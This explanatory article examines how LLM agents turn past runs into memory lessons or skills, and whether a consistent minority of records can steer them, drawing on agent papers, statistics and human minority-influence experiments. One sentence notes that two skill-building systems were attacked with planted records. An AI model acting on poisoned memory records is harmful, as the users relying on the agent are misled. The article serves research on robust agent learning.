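# Can a small, consistent minority of experiences steer what a language-model agent learns?

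## How a language-model agent turns experiences into lessons

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks over many steps using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model picks an action (open a file, run code, click a link), the program executes it, and the model reads the result and picks the next action. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, describes three inputs to each choice: a fixed instruction, the latest observation, and any text the agent has fetched from its memory.

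The memory lets an agent learn without training. Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It is expensive, and companies that sell access to their strongest models usually don't release the weights. A memory is ordinary text outside the model. If the line "recalculate all formulas before saving" is added to it, the same model may handle the next spreadsheet differently, even though its weights haven't changed.

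In many agents a language model also writes such lines, after reading records of past runs. The records seldom all support the same lesson. Three out of twenty may support one lesson while the other seventeen support different ones or are irrelevant. If those three can determine what goes into memory, a small, consistent minority of experiences steers the agent. That may be justified, because the three may reflect something real, or it may be a mistake. How easily this happens depends a good deal on how the agent turns records into lessons.

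### From one run to the next

Take an invented agent that fills in workbooks for an accounting firm. Its learning has five steps.

1. Recording. The agent finishes a run and saves an experience: the task, the actions and the outcome. Papers also call this a trajectory. One record might read: add totals to the March sheet; wrote formulas in column F; client rejected the file because the totals showed up blank.
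2. Selecting. Hundreds of records will not fit into one reading, so the program picks some, for instance the latest ones or only the failures.
3. Writing. A language model in the role of reflector reads the selection and writes a lesson, meaning a rule, insight or skill for later runs. Here it writes "enter totals as fixed numbers, not formulas". (A summarizer is a broader thing: a language model that condenses many texts into one, whether or not a lesson comes out.)
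4. Consolidating. The memory already holds other lessons, which the new one may repeat, refine or contradict. Consolidation merges the new with the old.
5. Retrieving. In April another workbook arrives. The agent fetches the lessons that look relevant, or loads them all, and the model reads them along with the task.

The April run then becomes an experience in its turn. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop as two equations, which in words come to this:

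```
action     = policy(input, read(memory, input), goals)
new memory = update(memory, input, action, feedback, reward)
```

An agent's memories shape its actions, which in turn shape the memories it stores next. Du concludes that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. For example, once the accounting agent enters every total as a fixed number, it stops producing runs in which formulas work, so it gets no more evidence against the rule.

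### What the reflector reads and what it writes

The simplest design draws lessons from one run at a time. *Reflexion* (2023) uses an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that writes a critique after a failed trial. The critique is added to memory, and the actor reads it on the next attempt. No step compares one run with another. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (October 2026) still uses this design, in an agent for household devices. It keeps at most three critiques and drops the oldest first, so two critiques that agree are enough to form a majority.

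In *Generative Agents* (2023), each character in a simulated town keeps a memory stream, a log of observations. A language model rates every entry for importance from 1 to 10. When the ratings of the latest entries add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the character reflects. The model lists questions about recent events, retrieves relevant memories and writes a more general statement with pointers to the entries it cites. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives the retrieval score as a weighted sum of an entry's recency, importance and relevance. A few dramatic events can therefore reach the reflection step ahead of a much larger number of dull ones. Sixteen entries rated 10 are enough to trigger a reflection, as are 151 entries rated 1, and a higher rating also makes an entry more likely to be retrieved.

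In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) moved to lessons that hold across tasks. Their reflector reads either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or a list of successes from different tasks. It also sees the current list of rules and can add, edit, upvote or downvote rules. A new rule starts with a weight of 2. An upvote or an edit adds one, a downvote subtracts one, and the rule is removed when its weight reaches zero. The reflector votes on rules because even a successful run can be a poor example and mislead it, which is directly relevant to whether a minority of experiences can steer learning. With the rules and some retrieved examples of past successes, the agent answered 39% of a set of multi-step questions correctly, against 28% for the same kind of agent without the learning.

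*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name in which the reflector reviews one run at a time, with different writing instructions for successes and failures. After a success, it explains why the run worked. After a failure, it reflects on the causes and formulates a way to prevent them. A language model judges whether the run succeeded, and on a set of shopping-site tasks its verdict matched the true outcome 72.7% of the time. Each run yields at most three memory items, which the system adds to the memory without merging or pruning. For a new task it retrieves, by default, only the items from the single most similar past task. Under that default, the system doesn't weigh old runs against one another, so a minority's chance of steering the agent depends on how often one of its runs is the closest match. Agreement among runs does matter in a variant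 that Ouyang and colleagues also tested, because there the reflector compares several attempts at the same task and looks for what consistently led to success.

By 2026 much of the work had shifted from loose rules to skills, which are lasting instruction files that tell an agent how to do a recurring kind of task. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes skills for spreadsheets, slides and other documents. Coding agents also keep files of standing notes, often named CLAUDE.md. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* describes those files as one form of the broader principle that an agent manages its own memory.

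*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds one shared set of skills from many users' sessions. The system groups sessions by the skill each one used. For each group, a language model reads the successes and failures together to see which parts of the skill work and which need fixing. It then refines the skill, creates a new one or leaves it unchanged. Each night the system runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and it sends the new version to all users the next morning only if it does better. In a six-day simulation with eight users, scores on social tasks such as summarizing workplace messages rose from 54.0% to 60.3%. Pooling sessions is appealing because one user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a personal quirk, but it also means that a few sessions can affect every user's agent.

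*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed batch of runs, mostly from a real spreadsheet agent. Separate analysts, all copies of one model, each read a single run and propose a patch to the skill. The analyst of a failed run can open the output file, compare it with the correct answer and test a fix before proposing a patch. The model then merges the patches in groups of up to 32, and merges the results again until one patch remains. Applied to Anthropic's spreadsheet skill, this method raised one Qwen model's pass rate on held-out tasks from 48.3% to 69.8%. Ni and colleagues merge all the patches together because a skill edited after each run can depend on the order of the runs. In a comparison that used only failed runs, merging the patches together gave 65.8%, while editing the skill after every run gave 61.8%.

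Both skill-building systems have since served as targets for attacks with planted records.

### Where the counts disappear

To define terms for how strong a minority is, suppose the accounting agent's reflector reads twenty runs. In three of them, all for one client, the client's viewer showed formula cells as blank, and replacing the formulas with fixed numbers solved the problem. In eleven others, the formulas correctly updated the totals when someone later corrected a figure. The remaining six involved no totals.

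The support for a lesson is the number of experiences that favour it, so "enter totals as fixed numbers" has a support of three. Its share is the support divided by the number of experiences the reflector reads, here 3/20, or 15%. If the selection step passes on only failed runs, say five including these three, the share rises to 60% although the runs themselves haven't changed. Consistency is the degree to which the minority's experiences point to the same lesson. The three runs are fully consistent. If the diagnoses had instead been a corrupt file, a wrong column and a missing font, each would have had a support of one. Overweighting means giving a minority more influence on the lesson than its evidence warrants, given its number, independence and context. "Use fixed numbers for this client" seems a fair reading of the twenty runs, while "Always use fixed numbers" seems to overweight the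 three, though judging this properly requires a standard for how much weight three such runs deserve.

A reflector that writes prose can leave out all of these numbers. The lesson "Enter totals as fixed numbers" reads the same whether three runs support it or nineteen, and it omits the eleven contrary runs. A ReasoningBank item has a title, a description and a content field, but no field for a count. The original run is stored with the item, so a person could go back and check.

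SkillClaw comes closer to recording how much evidence supports each lesson. One version of its instructions requires the model to save an evidence file with every change, listing the sessions behind it and their successes and failures. But the working agent reads the skill itself, which has fields for a name, a description, a category and the instructions. In one mode, the system also rebuilds its workspace each round without carrying over the evidence files. SkillClaw's instructions to the model set no minimum number of sessions for a change. The model is told to skip when the evidence is "too weak or ambiguous" and must judge for itself when that is the case.

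The integer ExpeL attaches to each rule tracks edits to the rule, not the number of runs that support it. Each reading may apply at most one operation to an existing rule, so a list of successes adds one to the weight whether one run in it fits the rule or all of them do. Rewording a rule also adds one, and the new wording keeps the weight of the old. The reflector may also downvote a rule merely because it duplicates another. A weight of 3 could come from one addition and one upvote, or from one addition and one rewrite with no further support.

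Ni and colleagues counted how many patches supported each theme. In one spreadsheet experiment with 323 patches, the most common theme, recalculating formulas and checking the result, appeared in 55.1% of them. Three other themes appeared in 54.8%, 42.7% and 16.4%, and some that entered the skill appeared in only 3% to 5%. These are shares of patches, not of the 200 runs (one per task). The published excerpts of the finished skill include none of these figures. They use capital letters and phrases like "non-negotiable" instead, and the format would allow the same capitals for a rule supported by only three patches.

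It is unclear how the merge treats rare patches, because Ni and colleagues' description doesn't fully match the prompt they print. They say the merging model is instructed to prefer prevalent patterns and discard idiosyncratic ones. The prompt includes instructions to treat recurrence as evidence of a systematic property and to "include all unique, non-redundant edits", but no instruction to discard rare ones. In practice, many rare observations ended up in 13 side files that the agent can consult when needed. That is arguably a sensible place for a lesson about one client's viewer, provided the agent opens the right file.

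Losing count of how often something happened can hurt a minority of experiences as well as help it. Du describes an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and repeatedly summarizes its own history. After a week, that history has been summarized at least three times, and a rare but vital instruction from the first day, such as never to call the production database directly, is the sort of detail that tends to vanish. Du offers this as an illustration rather than a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible because a summarizer given only the previous summary cannot restore what that summary left out.

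### Writing, displacement and behaviour

"The minority steered the agent" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the reflector wrote down the minority's lesson. For the accounting agent, this means the fixed-numbers rule is now in memory. It may have been added alongside "keep formulas so that totals update", in which case the memory has gained information about an awkward viewer and lost nothing. A stronger claim is displacement, which means the new rule has replaced or overruled a better one. To show displacement, a researcher has to compare the whole memory before and after, and needs an independent way to judge which rule was better.

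Even after an agent writes a lesson, its later behaviour may not change. The agent may never retrieve the lesson, or may read it and do something else. ReasoningBank's prompt, for example, instructs the agent to discuss at each step whether it wants to use each memory item. A test may also reject the lesson before the agent can use it. Over six nights, SkillClaw drafted new skill text for social tasks three times, and its nightly comparison admitted one of the drafts. But retrieval can also give a lesson more weight than the writing step did. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can replay a skill from one successful run in a situation it no longer fits, and that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in retrieval.

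Showing that an agent's behaviour has changed requires a controlled comparison. In *MC-EvoBench*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a saved memory or skill file shows only that something inside the agent changed. They let agents gather experience in the video game Minecraft, then reset the world so that no tools or terrain carry over. They compare performance after related experience, unrelated experience, the related experience in shuffled order, and no experience. Related experience brought no stable improvement. It did not help on either of the two tool-making tests, and a small gain on a wood-crafting test depended on one of five random seeds.

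Security studies usually report an attack success rate, the fraction of test cases in which planted or altered experiences produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Each study defines its own version, and two rates are comparable only if they measure the same stage.

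## How much weight a consistent minority deserves

To say that a reflector gave a minority too much weight, we need a standard for the right amount. Most of that standard comes from elementary statistics, and a small invented example shows where the reasoning tends to go wrong.

### Thirty runs and one optional step

An agent has edited 30 files. In 27 runs it edited the file directly, and 24 of those runs succeeded. In the other three it made a copy first and edited that (step S), and all three succeeded. Should the reflector write "always use S"?

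The raw success rates favour S, 100% against 89%, but a rate based on three runs is unreliable. A standard correction starts from a prior, a belief about the success rate before any runs, and updates it with the results. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads belief over the rates between 0 and 1. Beta(1,1) is flat, which makes every rate equally likely at the start. After s successes in n runs it becomes Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), with this mean:

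```
estimated success rate = (s + 1) / (n + 2)
```

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. The estimate is then 25/29 (0.86) without S and 4/5 (0.80) with it. This reverses the order, but S still has a 43% chance of being the better method, so three successes of this kind are not enough to justify a rule.

The flip is partly due to the flat prior, which pulls an estimate from three runs towards one half much more than an estimate from 27. Someone who expected S to work about as well as direct editing would put S slightly ahead. The case for a rule would still be weak, because even if S made no difference, three runs with it would all succeed about 70% of the time (0.89 cubed).

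Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, apply the same correction to an agent's skills. They argue that a single failure may be an accident, and that a reflector can turn it into a harmful rule. They show that after one run, the corrected estimate has the lower expected squared error if the true success rate is between about 9% and 91%. For a skill that nearly always works, the raw rate is better. With each of two DeepSeek models, their own agent solved 28 of 40 financial-reasoning tasks using corrected estimates, compared with 15 and 18 using raw rates. On a different agent program, the two models solved 21 and 26 tasks with corrected estimates, compared with 21 and 23 with raw rates. Many of the raw-rate runs on their own agent stopped before producing a valid output, so better estimation may explain only part of the larger gap there.

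### The same totals, split by file type

Now suppose the three failed direct edits and the three runs with S were all on locked files. The totals are the same as before.

| Files | Method | Successes | Raw rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | direct | 24 of 27 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| All | with S | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Locked | direct | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Locked | with S | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
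| Ordinary | direct | 24 of 24 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary | with S | no runs | – | 0.50 |

There is now a 99% probability that S is the better method on locked files. A check that needs no prior supports the same conclusion less strongly. If S made no difference, the three successes among the six locked-file runs would all fall on the runs with S one time in twenty. The agent should therefore learn to use S on locked files, but it still has no justification for always using S, because it never tried S on an ordinary file and direct editing never failed there. A minority of 10% can thus deserve a lesson, as long as the lesson covers only the situation its runs came from.

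If the reflector picks the situation after seeing the results, it may pick one that matches the failures by luck, because files differ in many ways. A property that applies to three of the 27 direct edits at random has a 1 in 2,925 chance of matching exactly the three failures. That hardly matters with ten candidate properties, but with a thousand, the chance of at least one such match is about 29%. A match with a lock is less likely to be luck, because a lock is a plausible reason for an edit to fail, whereas a file name starting with M isn't.

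Some memory systems already estimate how useful a memory is in each situation. *Memory as Belief* (2026) represents this estimate as a Beta distribution that depends on the current task. *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that evidence accumulates fastest for general procedures such as navigation and more slowly for specialized ones such as heating and cooling, which still keep high estimates where they apply. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of rules extracted from agents that learn by trial and reward, reports a rule's support and confidence separately from its coverage, so that nobody mistakes a precise but rare rule for a broad one. Requiring 90% confidence proved too strict for one version of the system, which admitted so few rules that it fell back on its default for every decision in the test.

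Rare lessons can be useful. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM deploys with its agents. The system drew 290 lessons from 147 runs and merged near-duplicates into 191 guidelines, 144 of which came from a single lesson each. On 168 tasks in simulated apps, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% with no guidelines, 82.7% with a twelve-rule summary and 89.3% with the full set.

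That comparison changes the amount of advice as well as its rarity. A closer comparison starts with the 47 guidelines that had a support of two or more, with which the agent scored 85.7%. Adding the 144 one-offs gained only six tasks, and Jayaram and colleagues treat any difference under five as noise. A weaker model did better with about 29 selected guidelines (55.4%) than with all 199 of its own (51.2%). The case for keeping one-off lessons is therefore decent for a strong model, but doubtful for a weak one unless the system can select among them.

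### When three records count as one

The estimates above assume that each run is independent evidence. Three records of S working on a locked file are weaker evidence if they are retries on the same file, and copies of a single run add no evidence beyond that run.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. Let r be the correlation between any two records, which is 0 if their results are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If each of n records has variance v, their average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent records has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would be equally informative:

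```
m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)
```

Three records count as 3 when r is 0, as 1.5 when r is 0.5, and as 1 when r is 1. For any r above zero, the effective size never exceeds 1/r, however many records come in. Clemen and Winkler (1985) likewise concluded in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that sources with related errors are together equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

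If the three locked-file successes are copies of one run, the estimate for S drops from 0.80 to 0.67. If the three failures are also copies of one run, the estimate for direct editing rises from 0.20 to 0.33, and the probability that S is better falls from 99% to 83%. "Use S on locked files" is then a reasonable guess that the agent should test.

Dependence also reduces the majority's effective evidence, usually by more than the minority's. Suppose r is 0.2 within each group and 0 between the groups. The 27 direct edits then count as 4.4 records and the three runs with S as 2.1. The minority makes up 10% of the records but about a third of the effective evidence. A headcount can thus overstate a majority whose runs resemble one another, as well as a minority made of copies.

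Measured values of r come mostly from language models that act as judges, for example by picking the better of two answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges from five models with two prompts each. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4, even though each was far more accurate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could raise that to at most about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

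*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies language models that produce trading signals, gives the two extremes for a majority vote among three voters who are each right with probability p. The majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p) if the voters are independent, and with probability p if they are identical. For p = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with independent voters and 70% with identical ones, the same as one voter alone.

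An agent's runs usually come from one model, so their mistakes are probably correlated too, though none of these three studies measured that. Jayaram and colleagues describe a case consistent with this. Several runs had produced a guideline to keep fetching pages of results until one came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task that it had passed without the guideline. They comment that support measures "recurrence, not correctness", and they had to fix the guideline's wording by hand.

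A handful of runs is too few to estimate r, but a program can exclude records that are obviously related. The agent in *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps hypotheses about how its environment responds to actions, and ordinary code decides when a hypothesis becomes a rule. A rule meant for reuse across episodes needs support from at least two episodes and two different objects. All the readings from one experiment count as a single test, and the event that first suggested a hypothesis can't be used to establish it. Successes the agent achieved by following a rule don't count as new support for it either, which stops the rule from generating its own evidence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the system succeeded on 66.4% of a set of simulated household tasks, against 42.5% for a matched version that used no learned rules. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how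 much the counting restrictions contributed.

### Contradicting and silent records

A majority of records can fail to support a lesson without counting against it. A record counts against a lesson if it would be less likely were the lesson true, and it is neutral if it would be equally likely either way. The 24 successful edits of ordinary files are neutral on "use S on locked files", and another 2,400 like them would leave the estimates for locked files at 0.20 for direct editing and 0.80 for S. But if the agent edited ten more locked files directly without trouble, the estimate for direct editing on locked files would rise to 11/15, or 0.73, leaving little reason to prefer S.

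Whether a record contradicts a lesson depends on how the reflector words the lesson. Those 24 successes contradict "editing fails without S" but don't bear on "editing a locked file fails without S". In the accounting example, the eleven runs in which formulas updated correctly contradict "always enter totals as fixed numbers" but don't bear on "use fixed numbers for this client". The six runs without totals don't bear on either lesson. A share computed over all the records includes those that don't bear on the lesson. Step S appears in 3 of 30 runs, but in 3 of the 6 that involve a locked file.

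Wang and colleagues build the distinction into their agent. If the condition for a rule never arose, or the outcome was unclear, the test is inconclusive and counts neither for nor against the rule. An outcome that every rival hypothesis predicted is also given no weight. A real counterexample first narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence covers. If too little evidence is left, the rule no longer influences the agent's plans, but the program keeps the evidence in case later results support the rule again.

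When a record doesn't mention a problem, we need to know what it would have included before counting it as evidence. Suppose a reflector reads three reports of a crash and 27 logs that don't mention one. If the program logs every crash, the 27 logs are evidence that crashes are rare. If it logs only the final file, they may not be evidence. Records that don't mention a problem also help show how often a lesson about it will be useful. If six of thirty runs involve locked files, the rule about S matters in a fifth of them.

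### Share, support and vividness

How a reflector actually behaves, as opposed to how it should, is an empirical question, and three simple models of its behaviour are worth comparing.

Under a share model, a minority's influence depends on its share of the records. Under a support model, it depends only on the number of matching records and jumps at a threshold, most likely two or three. Under a vividness model, it depends on how much the records stand out, for example through a dramatic failure, unusually precise detail or emphatic wording.

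Agent designers have built versions of the last two models into software. Wu and colleagues patch a skill once the same failure has appeared twice, and the IBM system's retrieval mode always loads guidelines with a support of three or more. The importance ratings in *Generative Agents* are a kind of vividness score. A reflector that only reads records and writes prose has no such rule, and might follow any of the models or a mixture of them.

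The models differ most clearly when the pool of records grows while support stays fixed.

| Model | Pool grows from 30 to 300, support stays at 3 | Support grows from 1 to 3, pool stays at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Share | influence falls, as the share drops from 10% to 1% | influence rises steadily |
| Support | no change | influence jumps at the threshold |
| Vividness | no change, unless the new records are more striking | little change if one record was already striking |

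Experiments that vary support and pool size separately can therefore tell the models apart, and similar designs show how people count repeated opinions. However, a language model given 300 records may overlook three of them. Its output would then match the share model's prediction without the language model having weighed the records.

None of the three models is right in general. The minority's influence should fall if the 270 new records contradict it, as the share model predicts, but stay the same if they contain no evidence either way, as the support model predicts. Vividness is a poor guide in both cases, except when a striking record also contains more information, such as an exact error message.

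A fixed threshold also becomes easier to reach by chance as an agent's records grow. Suppose 1% of runs fail in a particular way by accident. Thirty runs will contain two or more such failures about 4% of the time, but 300 runs will contain them about 80% of the time. An agent that writes a lesson whenever it sees two matching failures will therefore write more and more lessons from coincidence.

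### Means, medians and lists of rules

In robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are wrong, the breakdown point measures how large a minority must be to take over an estimate. It is the smallest fraction of the data that, if replaced with arbitrary values, can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

Suppose five runs took 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 minutes. The mean and the median are both 6. If a logging error turns the 8 into 800, the mean jumps to 164.4 and the median stays at 6. A second error that turns the 7 into 700 still leaves the median at 6, but a third can move it anywhere. An estimate's breakdown point is the fraction of the data that must be corrupt before the estimate can be moved arbitrarily far. For the mean it is effectively zero in a large sample, because one bad value is enough, and for the median it is half. No estimate of this kind can do better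 than half, because beyond that point the corrupt values could just as well be the real ones.

A reflector that writes a list of rules can add a minority's lesson without changing the others, so it works differently from both a mean and a median. An outlier drags the mean away from the other values, but three unusual runs can add a line about S and leave the line about direct editing as it was. The list can also include the minority's lesson in full, sometimes on the strength of one record, whereas the median ignores how extreme a minority's values are. A list therefore has no single breakdown point. One bad record may be enough to put a false rule into memory. Removing a good rule may take many more, or very few if the consolidation step keeps the list short.

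The closest theory is list-decodable learning, which deals with data that are mostly bad. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) explains that when less than half the data are good, no method can guarantee a single accurate answer, but one may be able to produce a short list containing at least one accurate answer. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), the list needs on the order of 1/α answers, where α is the fraction of good data, and the unavoidable error often grows without limit as α approaches zero. If 10% of the data are good, the list needs roughly ten answers.

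This guarantee means that a correct minority, such as three sound records in thirty, needn't be lost, but finding the accurate candidate takes further evidence. An agent that loads its whole list of rules into every run skips that step and may follow the nine bad candidates as readily as the good one.

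## What experiments on people found about consistent minorities

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied groups in which most people say one thing and a few say another. Their experiments vary the quantities that distinguish the three models above: how many voices agree, what share of the group they make up, and how much they stand out. People in groups also worry about looking foolish, which a reflector presumably doesn't, so the most useful experiments here separate that worry from the weighing of evidence.

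### One ally against a unanimous group

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a test in which a student sat with six to eight others and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were confederates, secretly working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Students who judged alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students who faced the unanimous group gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those 12 trials, though about a quarter of them never did. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) adds that Asch had told the confederates to speak firmly but not to argue, look at the student or act surprised, so the students were reacting to little more than the answers themselves.

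Asch also varied the number of opponents. Subjects answered wrongly 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. The rate then levelled off, and was 31.2% against fifteen. This resembles the support model with a threshold of about three opponents.

Students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room gave the correct answer. Even when the lone dissenter always chose a line further off than the majority's, the error rate fell to 9%. But dissent helped only while it continued. After a partner who had answered correctly for six trials joined the majority, students made about as many errors as those who had never had a partner.

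These results show that a minority can weaken a majority's influence, but not that it can persuade people of something false. The students could see the lines, and the ally made it easier to report what they saw. A reflector is in a similar position if it can check a claim against an output file, but not if it has only the records.

The basic finding has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line test in Bern as part of a study of 210 people and found an error rate of 33%. They also cite an average of 25% over 44 close replications. Paying for correct answers in the Bern study reduced the error rate to 25%, so some of the students had been going along because they lost nothing by being wrong. Privacy seems to matter more than money. A Macmillan textbook reports that people who heard the group's answers but wrote down their own in private almost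 never went along. Much of what Asch measured was therefore reluctance to disagree in public, and his results are a poor guide to how a reflector will read twenty records.

### Blue slides called green

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969), in *Influence of a Consistent Minority*, reversed Asch's design by putting the confederates in the minority. Each group of four real participants and two confederates looked at 36 slides, all in different shades of blue, and named the colour of each aloud. In the consistent condition the confederates called every slide green. In the inconsistent condition, which had eleven groups, they called 24 slides green and 12 blue, in random order.

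The real participants answered "green" 8.42% of the time when the confederates were consistent and 1.25% of the time when they were inconsistent. People tested without confederates said "green" about 0.25% of the time. The 8.42% figure is an average of three slides per person, but the influence was very uneven. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux found that 32% of the participants yielded. If the rest never said "green", those who yielded said it on an average of nine or ten slides each.

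The gap between the two conditions is larger than the number of green answers can explain. The inconsistent pair said "green" two-thirds as often as the consistent pair, so if influence were proportional to that count, participants would have answered "green" about 5.6% of the time. Even if every "blue" cancelled out one "green", the figure would be 2.8%. Unbroken agreement seems to have added to the effect. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, though, because participants in the same group heard one another, so the 1,584 answers from eleven groups are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent answers would be.

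After the slides, participants took a second test, which they thought was an unrelated study of vision. Each person, now alone, looked at 16 coloured discs, ten of them ambiguous, and wrote down whether each was blue or green. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, report that people who had heard the consistent minority now called some discs green that others usually see as closer to blue. The shift was stronger among those who had not said "green" in front of the group. Moscovici and Personnaz concede that participants' perception may not have changed. Someone who has heard "green" dozens of times may just think of the word more easily.

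A minority can vary its answers and still be consistent, if the variation follows a pattern. In *Patterning of the Minority's Responses and Their Influence on the Majority* (1974), Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki had some confederates say "green" every time, while others said "green" to some slides and "green-blue" to others. The minority had more influence when its answers varied with the brightness of the slides than when it always said "green". When it gave the same two answers in random order, it had little or no influence. Answers that vary with brightness suggest that the confederates are responding to what they see, whereas an answer that never varies could come from stubbornness or poor eyesight.

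An agent's records can differ in the same way. Three records resemble the patterned minority if they recommend step S for locked files and other records show that it wasn't needed for ordinary files. They resemble the rigid minority if they recommend S regardless of the type of file.

### Does a minority change what people privately think?

Serge Moscovici explained these results with conversion theory, which holds that majorities and minorities influence people through different processes. When a majority disagrees with someone, that person compares answers and wonders why theirs is different. They may go along in public without thinking further about the slide itself. When a minority disagrees, people first assume it is wrong. If it persists and seems sure of itself, they start looking at the slide again to check whether the minority might be right. They still avoid agreeing openly, because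 that would make them deviants too. The theory therefore predicts that majorities mainly produce compliance, a public change without a private one, and that minorities mainly produce conversion, a private change that may appear late or only indirectly.

Moscovici and Personnaz used afterimages to test whether a minority can change how people see a colour. Someone who looks at a blue slide and then at a white screen sees a yellow-orange patch; after a green slide, the patch is red-purple. If a minority makes people see a blue slide as greener, the afterimage should shift towards red-purple even if they still call the slide blue. The participants, all women students in Paris, did not know how a slide's colour relates to the colour of its afterimage, so they couldn't adjust their reports to fit.

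Each participant sat with one confederate, who called every slide green. The experimenter handed out made-up figures for how many earlier participants had also seen green, either 18.2% or 81.8%, so the same confederate represented a minority for some participants and a majority for others. Participants privately rated their afterimages on a scale from 1 (yellow) to 9 (purple), before and after hearing her.

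In the second of two experiments, with 14 people in each condition, the average rating in the minority condition rose from 5.10 to 6.35, and then to 6.59 after the confederate left the room. In the majority condition it fell from 5.06 to 4.85 and then 4.71. The first experiment showed a similar pattern, but its minority condition started with the lowest ratings, so part of the rise may have been a drift back towards the average. The second experiment doesn't have that problem.

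Other laboratories did not find the same difference between minorities and majorities. Moscovici and Personnaz note that Doms and Van Avermaet (1980) reproduced the shift with a minority, but also found one with a majority after the confederate had left. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, cite that study and one by Sorrentino, King and Leo (1980) as evidence against the idea that only minorities produce hidden change. Robin Martin (1998) later published several attempted replications that also failed to support that idea. The afterimage studies are therefore weak evidence that a minority changes perception, and even weaker evidence that a majority doesn't.

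The broader claim, that minorities have more influence in private than in public, has better support. *Minority Influence* (Wood, Lundgren and colleagues, 1994) combined 97 studies and compared public answers, private answers to the same question, and private answers to a related question that the minority had not directly addressed. Minorities had the largest effect on private answers to the related question. They had less effect on answers to the same question, whether public or private, and majorities usually influenced those answers more. Minorities that seemed more consistent also had more influence.

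A minority's measured influence may also depend on when it is measured. In an experiment from the thesis *Individual and group differences in minority influence*, either two or four confederates in a group of six argued against giving students a say in tuition increases. Four confederates changed more attitudes immediately, while two had more effect on what people did later. The overall results were mixed.

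Conversion theory attributes this pattern to deeper thinking. A simpler explanation is that people may be partly persuaded by a minority but hide it on any question where their agreement would be obvious. The two explanations imply different behavior in a reflector, which has no reputation to protect. If hiding explains the human pattern, a reflector should write down the minority's lesson openly.

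### How influence grows with numbers

Latane and Wolf reject the idea of two processes. In their account, majorities and minorities influence people in the same way and differ only in amount. The influence of N people who agree is

```
influence = s × N^t,  with t below 1
```

where s is the influence of one person. Because t is below 1, each additional person adds less than the one before. When two camps disagree, their influences pull in opposite directions.

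One of the experiments they describe comes close to a reflector's task. Participants read a page of one-word descriptions of a stranger, each from a different acquaintance, and rated how much they would like the stranger from −100 to +100. Each page had up to 12 positive and 12 negative words, and each participant rated 216 strangers. Nobody else was present whose approval they could win or lose. The first description moved the rating by about 22 points, and after that, influence grew roughly as the square root of the number of descriptions. On mixed pages, people appeared to subtract the smaller influence from the larger.

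By this formula, positive descriptions from twelve acquaintances raise the rating by 76 points (22 × √12). Negative descriptions from three more take away 38 points, half of that gain. If every description counted equally, the three would cancel only a quarter of it.

Whether this gives the minority too much weight depends on how independent the descriptions are. It does if the fifteen descriptions come from independent, equally reliable acquaintances. But if the correlation within each camp is 0.2 and the camps are independent of each other, the effective-sample formula makes the twelve worth 3.8 independent descriptions and the three worth 2.1. It is then reasonable for the three to cancel about half of the twelve's effect. People may be applying a habit that suits ordinary life, where those who agree have often talked to one another.

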